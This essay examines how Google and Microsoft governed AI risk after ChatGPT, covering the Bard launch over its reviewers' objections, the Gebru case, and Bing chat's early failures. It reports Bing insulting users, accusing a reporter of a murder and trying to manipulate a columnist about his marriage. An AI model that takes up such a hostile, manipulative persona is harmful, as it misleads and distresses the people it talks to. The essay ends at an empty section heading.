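# How large technology companies responded to AI risk after ChatGPT, and whether employee dissent changed what they did

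## What the companies had promised, and how staff can object

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) to a mass public. Google and Microsoft each released a rival chatbot to the public within four months. Both companies said they were acting responsibly, and both had set up written principles and review bodies years before. Some of their employees thought the companies were breaking those promises. Between 2018 and 2026, current and former employees and outside critics objected to particular products, contracts and rules at several large AI companies, and some of them lost their jobs. People disagree about how much these objections changed what the companies did.

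Most of the promises were a form of self-governance, in which a company sets its own rules, reviews and commitments and can change them without outside consent. Much of the objection came from staff because they could often see whether their company was following its own rules, while outsiders seldom could.

### Google's principles and reviewers

Google published seven AI principles in June 2018. Under them, its AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other six. Google called these "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", and added a list of things it would not build, including weapons. The wording left much to Google's judgement. For instance, Google would proceed where it believed the likely benefits "substantially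 exceed" the foreseeable risks.

Six months later Google explained who would apply the principles. A "responsible innovation" team assessed projects first, senior experts from around the company advised, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google had already done more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, but it held back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service.

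So the reviewers could reject projects, sometimes at a financial cost to the company. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) described how a financial firm asked Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, for an AI system to help decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a multibillion-dollar market, but its ethics committee of about 20 people voted unanimously against the project in October 2020. A system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. The executive council also held back new services for reading emotions from faces.

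Google's reviewers seem to have had less power over the company's own consumer products than over customers' requests. Any team can request advice, and reviewers also consider a stream of new research papers, product ideas and other projects, according to Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*. The summary doesn't mention any duty on a team to submit a product before release. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022), Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the responsible AI division, said that nothing required product groups such as Search and YouTube to get an ethics review, and that if his colleagues failed to persuade a product team, "it's not like they stop making the product". Lemoine was on paid leave when the article appeared, but he was hardly hostile to Google, which he thought was "heading in the right direction".

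Two other employees gave Bloomberg much the same account the following year, for an investigation that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). They said ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and research in delicate areas such as biometrics or children. A public chatbot released under Google's own name did not clearly fall under any of those exceptions. Google has since changed this, and Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves new model releases.

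### Microsoft's principles and its Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft adopted six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Two bodies oversaw them. According to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, the Aether Committee of researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff advised the company's leaders, and the Office of Responsible AI set company-wide rules and reviewed difficult cases.

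The principles were too vague for engineers to work from. Microsoft wrote a first set of rules, the Responsible AI Standard, for internal use in 2019 and tried it out on 12 teams. Some of them struggled with its open-endedness and wanted concrete requirements, as Microsoft (2021) acknowledged. The second version, which Microsoft (2022) published in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, supplied them. A team building an AI system had to:

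- write an impact assessment, an account of the system's likely effects on people and society, early in the work;
- get the approval of named reviewers before development started;
- set "Responsible Release Criteria", such as a maximum error rate, and test the system against them;
- report any "sensitive use" to the Office of Responsible AI.

A use is sensitive if it might deny someone an important service such as housing or health care, create a significant risk of physical or psychological harm, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes one such case. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for traffic stops, prison check-in and moving prisoners. An employee reported the request through a central tool, and a trained colleague investigated and passed it to a working group of the Aether Committee. The group refused to support the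 use in traffic stops because the technology was too likely to misidentify people, but it allowed a trial inside the prison with safeguards. Microsoft's senior leadership decides cases that are both new and high-stakes.

The Standard's rules for systems that failed their tests are the part that matters most for the later disputes. Under the section on human oversight, for example, a team that missed its release criteria had to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". For certain sensitive uses, the Office of Responsible AI would look at the results and "decide how to proceed". Neither rule automatically stopped a release, so a team could fully comply with the Standard and still ship a product with known faults if it had a plan for them and the right people had agreed.

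Most of what is known about refusals at either company comes from the companies themselves. Even Reuters relied on interviews with their ethics chiefs, who had reason to describe the cases where they had said no. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent committees might work better than any other solution, "but I don't think it's realistic".

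### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google's treatment of two of its researchers had damaged trust in these arrangements well before ChatGPT. Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI group, which was a responsible AI team, meaning a team that works to find and reduce harms from its company's AI products, whatever the company calls it. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology later used in ChatGPT, and Google asked her to withdraw it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular.

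Gebru left Google in December 2020, and the two sides disagree about how. She says Google fired her after she sent colleagues an email accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity, while Dean told staff that she had offered to resign and Google had accepted (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*).

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used automated software to search her own emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account, then dismissed her in February 2021. The company said she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Her union had already said it was "concerned" that Google was retaliating against her.

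Google then tried to repair its reputation. It put its scattered responsible AI teams under one vice president, Marian Croak, who announced in May 2021 that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021) added that the team would get a larger operating budget. A year later Google would not give Tech Brew any figures. Alex Hanna, who had resigned from the team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened," while Croak said the teams were still growing. Without figures, nobody outside Google could tell who was right, and because Croak had set no deadline, it was hard to show that Google had broken its promise.

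### ChatGPT and the "code red"

Google had the technology for a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. It had built one called LaMDA and kept it from general release. At a staff meeting in December 2022 an employee asked whether that had been a missed opportunity. Dean answered, as Entrepreneur relates, that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. (Pressure from staff, in other words, did not always run towards caution.)

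Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. After ChatGPT, waiting also became a commercial risk, because a rival might take the searches themselves. Grant and Metz, writing in The New York Times that December, reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected the work of many groups. The company reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference in May, so some people who normally worked on preventing harm were now helping to release products. Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase "code red", though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny the episode.

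The same event gave Microsoft an opportunity. It was OpenAI's partner and financial backer, and according to Chambers it had received a new OpenAI model in the summer of 2022 and immediately had testers look for weaknesses. Its search engine, Bing, had long trailed far behind Google's. By April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which threatened a Google contract that Fortune put at $3 billion a year. Both companies could now lose revenue with each month of extra testing. US congressman Bill Foster had told Reuters in 2021 that when you ask a company to give up profit for the good of society, it replies, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?"

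The pressure has not eased, and it shifts from company to company. In December 2025, OpenAI declared its own code red over Google's Gemini 3 model (Goldman, 2025).

### How employees object

Internal dissent means a company's own staff objecting to its conduct, whether privately, in public or by resigning. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when they are unhappy with an organisation, which he called voice (objecting from inside) and exit (leaving). A complaint carries more weight from someone who could easily work elsewhere, but once that person leaves, the company no longer has to listen to them at meetings.

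The mildest way to object is through internal review, where a reviewer marks a product as unready, or an official channel, where an employee reports a concern. The objection reaches people who can act on it, but it stays private, so the company can ignore it with little consequence. A petition shows how many people agree. More than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, signed an open letter supporting Gebru within days of her departure. Signing shows managers who objected, which is one reason others prefer to leak. The Times based its code red story partly on an internal memo and an audio recording, and Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and read internal documents. A leak involves customers, investors and politicians, but a company may treat it as a breach of confidentiality and fire the person responsible.

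Staff can also complain to a regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but only where a law covers the conduct, and much of what AI staff object to is legal. A union can speak for members who would be exposed if they spoke alone. The Alphabet Workers Union did this for Mitchell when Google suspended her access, but she still lost her job.

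Employees who resign and publicly explain why are using both exit and voice. Hanna and a colleague, Dylan Baker, left Google for a research institute that Gebru had founded, and both then spoke openly about the team they had left. Baker doubted that more money or staff would have helped: "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could."

### How to tell whether dissent changed anything

Four questions help distinguish one case from another: exactly what the objectors asked for, what the company did and when, what other pressures it faced at the time from competitors, customers, courts or governments, and whether the change lasted.

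An invented case shows the range of possible answers. A company releases a tool that identifies strangers from photographs. On 1 March, 400 employees sign a petition asking the company to withdraw it.

| Outcome | Definition | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The company drops the decision that staff objected to | It withdraws the tool |
| Partial change | The company grants some of what they asked and keeps the rest of its decision | It blocks searches for children's faces and keeps the tool |
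| Procedural change | The company adds a review, channel or statement and leaves the decision as it was | It sets up a photo ethics board and keeps the tool |
| No change | The company does none of these | It keeps the tool as it is |

Timing alone cannot show whether the petition caused a reversal. Suppose the company withdraws the tool on 8 March, a week after the petition, but a privacy regulator had threatened a heavy fine on 20 February and the company's lawyers had ordered the withdrawal on 27 February. The company would then have withdrawn the tool even if nobody had signed. A dated record of the decision, or an account from someone who took part in it, could help identify the cause. So could a comparison with a second product that faced the same legal threat but no employee complaints. Often both pressures will have contributed, for instance if an earlier complaint from staff brought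 the tool to the regulator's attention. Observers can also overlook the influence of staff, because a company may refuse a demand in public and quietly adopt it two years later.

Google changed some of its procedures after the Gebru case. The open letter asked those who had rejected the paper to explain their decision to the Ethical AI team, and asked Google to explain publicly what had happened and commit to academic freedom. Google held an internal inquiry but in February 2021 declined to disclose its findings. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), the company instead tied senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals, promised a simpler process for publishing research, added staff to work on retention, and set new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologised for the handling of the matter, but Gebru did not get her job back.

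Google announced the measures as the result of an inquiry into Gebru's departure, so the link between objection and response is unusually clear. Gebru said in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) that Google had agreed to do some of what it had fired her for requesting, "without holding anyone accountable". It is harder to establish how long the changes lasted. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) records a more consistent and transparent review of research papers. Hanna, who worked under that review until February 2022, called it "arbitrary" and said that what happened to a paper depended heavily on who reviewed it. When Tech Brew asked Google in June 2022 whether it had changed the process, the company declined to say.

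## Google releases Bard over its reviewers' objections, 2023

Google built Bard, its chatbot to rival ChatGPT, on LaMDA and opened it to the public on 21 March 2023, about six weeks after Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for Bing. Two of the employees who had assessed Bard's risks wanted Google to hold it back.

Google had held back similar systems before. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but then judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times for an April 2023 investigation, reposted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that Imagen, which generates images from text, tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release it, even though employees trying out Google's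 image models were disappointed that they could not generate people when other companies' models could.

According to the same document, reviewers "provide launch guidance", which might mean approving a product, approving it with recommendations, or asking for a broader rework. Most products passed if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. LaMDA had been through eleven reviews by then.

### From the "code red" to the launch

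Employees told Bloomberg, in the investigation that Insurance Journal reprinted, that Google's leaders became willing to take more risk in December 2022. The leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, told her staff at a meeting that month that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores its products for release readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she said a launch might need only "80, 85 percent, or something".

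Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took a similar message to a council of research and safety executives, telling them that Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for release. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff that Walker had said to the executives, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards. In January Google and its parent company, Alphabet, cut about 12,000 jobs, and the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs.

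Employees were already testing an early version called "Apprentice Bard" that month, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. Shortly before the launch, Google asked staff to try the product itself. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". A third reported that its advice on how to land a plane regularly led to a crash. Someone else wrote that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

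In February Google released a demonstration video in which Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. The same month an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

Staff raised the same worry at a company meeting on 2 March. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) summarises a CNBC report based on a leaked recording of the meeting. One employee asked why search should be the first big application of a technology that was poor at keeping to facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that "Bard is not search", but conceded that Google could not stop people from using it that way. Another employee called the rush to launch AI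 "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed and pointed to Google's long history in AI. Krawczyk also reminded staff that Bard had not launched and that Google was still testing it, 19 days before it opened to the public.

### What happened to the risk evaluation

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted an evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its launch. They believed that the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told The Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the evaluation.

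In response, Gennai told The Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the expanded analysis to a group of senior product, research and business leaders, who had approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

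The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the same person can add new risks to a document, soften the description of others and delete the conclusion. Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation in either statement, and what she told The Times reads as a reason for removing it. It remains unclear whether the reviewers were entitled to advise against a launch, and whether the senior leaders knew that they had done so.

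Google's own description of its process supports the reviewers on the first question, because it includes guidance on launches in their job. Calling something an experiment had not exempted it from review either. Google ran several reviews on AI Test Kitchen, a website where outsiders could try experimental uses of LaMDA, but it is unclear from Google's progress report whether any of those reviewers could have advised the company to keep the site closed.

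Neither investigation answers the second question. If the leaders read only Gennai's version, they saw a list of risks but didn't learn that the reviewers thought those risks were too great. That would have made the launch easier to approve, whatever Gennai intended.

### How far the leaks can be trusted

Most of the sources in both investigations are anonymous. The Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft and saw internal documents. Some of those people may also be among Bloomberg's 18 sources, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Unhappy employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

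The leaked messages are good evidence of what employees told each other but weaker evidence about Bard, because testers were looking for faults and a handful of alarming answers doesn't show how often the chatbot gave them. Neither investigation reports an error rate or compares Bard with ChatGPT on the same questions. The figure of 7,000 is the number of people who saw a message, and nobody reported how many of them wanted Google to cancel the launch.

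The Times and Bloomberg differ on some details even for a named source, El Mahdi El Mhamdi. He was a part-time Google researcher and university professor who used mathematical arguments to warn that the largest AI models carry unusual security and privacy risks. The Times reported that Google refused to let him publish a critical paper in January 2022, and that he rejected the changes it wanted and released the work through École Polytechnique. Bloomberg dated a paper of his on the same subject to late 2022 and reported that he had offered to drop his Google affiliation after the company questioned it. The two outlets may have been describing different papers. Both reported that he left Google in early 2023 because of how it treated this kind of work.

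Gennai confirmed, though, that her reviewers had written an evaluation, that she had changed it, and that senior leaders had then approved the launch, so these central facts about Bard do not depend on anonymous sources. The dispute is over how serious the original document made the risks sound and how much of that she removed. Neither report quotes the document.

### Google's defence

Google's main argument was that it had released Bard on a small scale. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) introduced the chatbot as an "early experiment" for people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Users had to join a waiting list. According to Search Engine Land, they also had to be over 18 and have a personal Google account, and Bard worked only in English. Google limited the number of exchanges in each conversation to keep answers "helpful and on topic", according to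 the launch post reproduced by TechPowerUp.

Some employees agreed with the company and told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others had long thought that Google should release new technology early, because public feedback would improve it faster. According to one former employee, Google's own engineers could struggle to access its most advanced models before the code red. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure OpenAI had created. Google's risk framework also gave this view some basis, since reviewers were supposed to consider the harm of not launching a product.

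Google also still had commercial reasons for caution, as Fortune (2023) noted on launch day. These reasons did not depend on its AI principles, and they help explain why Google limited the launch even as it hurried.

The company's broader assurances are harder to check. Brian Gabriel, a spokesman, told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that Google was "continuing to invest" in the teams that applied its principles. In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge its two main AI labs into Google DeepMind, saying this would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Google's *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* acknowledged a "natural tension" between boldness and responsibility but argued that the company could be bold in the long run only by being responsible from the beginning.

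At the end of the year, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* reported that the company had more than doubled its AI Principles reviews, to over 500, and now reviewed every generative AI project. If so, that was a real change from April, when two employees had described product reviews as almost entirely voluntary. But Google had also reviewed Bard, and released it over the reviewers' objections. The number of reviews does not show how many launches the reviewers delayed or stopped, and staff responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg that Google had instructed them not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them.

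### What users found

The first users soon encountered false answers, the fault testers had complained about most. When someone asked Bard for the maximum load of a particular washing machine, it invented three different answers, all wrong, according to a report quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. Bard gave the right figure when asked again, but the user could not tell which answer was right without checking the manual. Krawczyk's statement that Bard was "not search" did little to help, because people naturally asked it for facts. Google did include a "Google it" button, which suggested related searches that users could use to check Bard's answers.

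The warnings about dangerous advice are harder to assess. None of the reports on the launch describes anyone being hurt after following Bard's instructions. The small audience and the guardrails may have helped, or the alarming answers may have been rarer than the testers' messages suggested. Users also may not have relied on Bard for anything as dangerous as landing a plane.

Google soon expanded Bard. In May, it announced Bard's expansion to 180 countries, and in July it opened Bard in the European Union and Brazil, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Gemini*. In September, it connected Bard to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive accounts. Google's progress report for the year dates Bard's "initial launch" to May, which leaves out the seven weeks or so when Bard was a limited experiment.

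In February 2024 the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) argued that Google had not successfully put its AI Principles into practice. Its evidence included the connection to users' accounts and a Times report that Google was testing AI tools for at least 21 kinds of task, including giving life advice. These examples show that Google was increasingly willing to use AI for sensitive purposes, but they do not show that a review failed, since Google could have reviewed and approved each project.

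### What the objections changed

Google released Bard even though its reviewers had asked it to block the launch. The reviewers' objections could still have changed the product or the way Google released it.

| Feature | What Google did | Evidence of a link to the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Released Bard in the same month as the risk evaluation | No report of any delay |
| Label | Called Bard an "experiment" | Google credited its internal debates, but its leaders had settled on the word in December |
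| Access | Used a waiting list, admitted only adults and began with two countries | Google credited the debates for the limited launch in general, without mentioning the age limit |
| Conversation length | Capped the number of exchanges | None reported |
| Human-like language | Restricted Bard's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human | Gennai's team had warned about emotional attachment to chatbots, while Google credited its own testing |
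| Blocked topics | Wrote rules on which kinds of content Bard could produce | Google traced the rules to work on Bard, without crediting any objector |

Google told The Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the objectors won limits on the launch, though they failed to stop it. The dates cast doubt on this explanation for the "experiment" label. Bloomberg reported that Google's leaders chose the word in December to make the public more forgiving, about three months before the two reviewers wrote their evaluation. Google may have meant earlier debates, since its staff had argued about the risks of chatbots for years.

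It seems likely that years of review influenced how Google designed Bard, including its rules on human-like language, even though a direct request to stop the launch failed. Google's 2022 report listed people's tendency to see human traits in technology among the concerns about LaMDA. Before Bard's launch, Gennai's team had documented that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and could also spread false information and enable mass harassment online. According to the 2023 report, tests of Bard then found situations in which people might mistake it for a person, and Google restricted how Bard could describe itself. Nobody has published a record that connects these steps.

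Objecting inside Google seems to have become harder. The company introduced community guidelines for mailing lists and internal channels where employees had once openly voiced doubts. It said it wanted to reduce toxicity, but several employees told Bloomberg they saw the rules as a way of policing speech. Teams working on new AI features were also more closed off from one another, so fewer people knew enough to object. Ethics staff said speaking up had become futile. El Mhamdi had already left, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential researchers in modern AI, announced that he had resigned to speak freely about the technology's risks.

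### Where Google put its reviewers, 2022–2026

Google has moved its responsibility teams within the company several times. Published accounts of these moves don't trace individual staff, so they show where Google wanted this work done but give less information about what happened to the people who had reviewed Bard.

In 2022 Google put the Responsible Innovation group into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, for "more centralized governance". In April 2024 the company moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the teams needed "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai ended the memo by warning employees that Google was a business and that they should not use it "to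 fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a change in DeepMind's leadership on 5 August 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's handling of the Gebru case in 2020, left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations from California. He reports directly to Pichai but does not have the title of chief executive.

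Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. According to The Information, the change mattered little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. As in 2023, Google was trying to catch up with its competitors. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines.

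Later that month Google told staff that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and studied how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal first reported the move after seeing the internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026). Other accounts rely on her report and add little independent confirmation.

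Members of the team feared that they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* recounts that some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and that Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions a further fear that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Google denied that the move would weaken its safety work. It said that many teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

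Google's reason in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the one Pichai gave in 2024. If responsibility staff do better work close to the models, moving them to a policy division has a drawback, and Google did not explain in its statement why the move was still worthwhile. Global affairs also has an interest of its own, because its job includes persuading governments to trust Google, and a report that a new model could help someone build a weapon would make that job harder.

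When the Journal's report appeared, the team was due to move within days. Under the plan, the testers would work in a different division from DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves new models and receives their results. There is a reasonable case for this separation, because testers outside the division that builds the models can criticise a product without answering to the person who wants to ship it. But Gennai's group had that kind of separation in 2023, when it sat in the compliance office, and its reviewers still could not get their recommendation through to a decision. The team's influence will depend more on whether it can test models before release and whether the people approving a launch have to respond to its findings.

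## Microsoft launches Bing chat and closes an ethics team, 2023

Microsoft employees raised concerns about a planned chatbot around May 2022, long before Google's reviewers tried to block Bard. Ethicists and other staff wrote in several internal documents that the technology behind it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society, according to the Times investigation that Communications Today reposted. Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Ten days later it limited the length of conversations because users and reporters had published a series of the chatbot's hostile replies. The following month the company closed an ethics team that had been working with Bing's developers.

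### Warnings before the launch

The employees wrote the 2022 documents before Microsoft had a finished product to find faults in. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's account of its safety work on the product, dates its first tests of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, to late that summer. The employees were therefore predicting what such a system might do to society, which made it easy to put off acting on their warnings. The Times did not report what they wanted Microsoft to do.

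Later, some employees argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got details wrong, according to a person with direct knowledge of the conversations. Three people involved in the work told The Times that ethics experts had asked what data OpenAI used to build its systems and got no answer, even though transparency was one of Microsoft's principles.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the training data, and that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. Both accounts could be true if the ethics experts were not among those key people. According to Lokmat Times, the Wall Street Journal later reported that only a few teams at Microsoft could see the inner workings of OpenAI's models, such as their code. Access to the models' inner workings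 is different from access to training data, but Microsoft seems to have restricted both in much the same way.

Five current and former employees also said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce the rules written by its Office of Responsible AI. The Responsible AI Standard let a team release a product with known faults if it had a plan and the right approvals, so launching over the objections would not necessarily have broken those rules.

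OpenAI also wanted Microsoft to slow down. According to techyes's summary of another Journal report, OpenAI warned that releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 too early was risky, and that reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time. OpenAI knew the model better than Microsoft did, but it also had a competing product in ChatGPT, so its advice may not have been purely about safety.

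By then Microsoft had tested a version of the chatbot with the public in India. On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies he posted were genuine, but they resembled the ones that made news three months later. Microsoft did not disclose the Indian test at first, but it confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Semafor argued that Microsoft's transparency principle required it to share at least this kind of information.

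According to Madhyamam's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, Microsoft ran the Indian test against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it once the investigation appeared. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and had applied them to GPT-4. They may have done so at some other point, but by this account nobody submitted the Indian test to the board.

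### The first ten days

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In the launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) called it a "copilot for the web" that would improve search, answer questions in conversation and write text on request. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

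O'Brien reported for the Associated Press (AP), in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, that Microsoft had acknowledged the chatbot would get some facts wrong but had not expected it to be so belligerent. In a long conversation with O'Brien, Bing insulted his looks, claimed to have evidence tying him to a 1990s murder, and compared him to Stalin, Pol Pot and Hitler, according to Newser. It also complained about the AP's coverage of its mistakes.

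Other replies were more manipulative. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot questioned whether Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, was happy in his marriage (apicciano, *Microsoft looks to tame the nasty side of its Bing*). When a Washington Post reporter asked several questions and then revealed that they were a journalist, Bing replied that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023).

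Like the testers' complaints about Bard, these conversations don't show how often the problem occurred. Microsoft reported that 71% of users' ratings of Bing's answers in the first week were "thumbs up". But those ratings covered answers in general, so they reveal little about long conversations.

### Why long conversations went wrong

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

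Both causes make sense given how the system worked. For every reply, Bing sent the model the user's new message, the recent conversation, the top search results, and a set of standing instructions from Microsoft called the metaprompt. The model then predicted a suitable response to this input. At the start of a session there was no earlier conversation, so the input was mostly instructions and search results. By the sixteenth question, it could include 15 earlier questions and Bing's replies to them. If a user had spent those questions accusing Bing of lying, and Bing had answered sharply, the model had a long argument to continue. The hostility probably built up partly because Bing's earlier replies became part of the input.

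Microsoft wrote that this took "a lot of prompting" and that most users would never see it. The Post's exchange suggests it could sometimes take less, since the reporter had asked only "several questions", in Prakash's words.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation, including any quarrel, from the model's input. The model still tended to copy a user's tone, but shorter sessions gave it less text to copy from.

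The company said the change would affect few people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure does not measure how many people the new five-turn limit would cut off, because 50 messages make 25 turns.

Many users wanted their long chats back. In *The new Bing and Edge*, published five days after the cap by Microsoft's count, the company announced a small increase and promised to bring back longer conversations responsibly. It also planned to let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. Huculak's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) recorded three more increases in March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported another in June.

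| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (launch) | No cap | No cap |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By 14 March, users could again hold conversations of the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. Microsoft had not necessarily gone back to the product it launched, since it was changing Bing daily during the preview, and techyes described months of work to make long conversations usable again. But the strict cap lasted less than a week, and Microsoft kept expanding the product while dealing with the fault. Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023) reported on 22 February that the chatbot was coming to phones.

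Microsoft defended its testing by saying that its staff would not typically come across such long, intricate sessions, and that the limited public preview was meant to find them. Before the launch, red teams, which deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had put Bing through numerous rounds of testing, and other testers had looked for weaknesses without trying to attack it. Still, Microsoft could have expected some people to talk to a conversational product for an hour, and Gupta had posted his complaint on Microsoft's forum 11 weeks before the launch.

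### The Ethics and Society team

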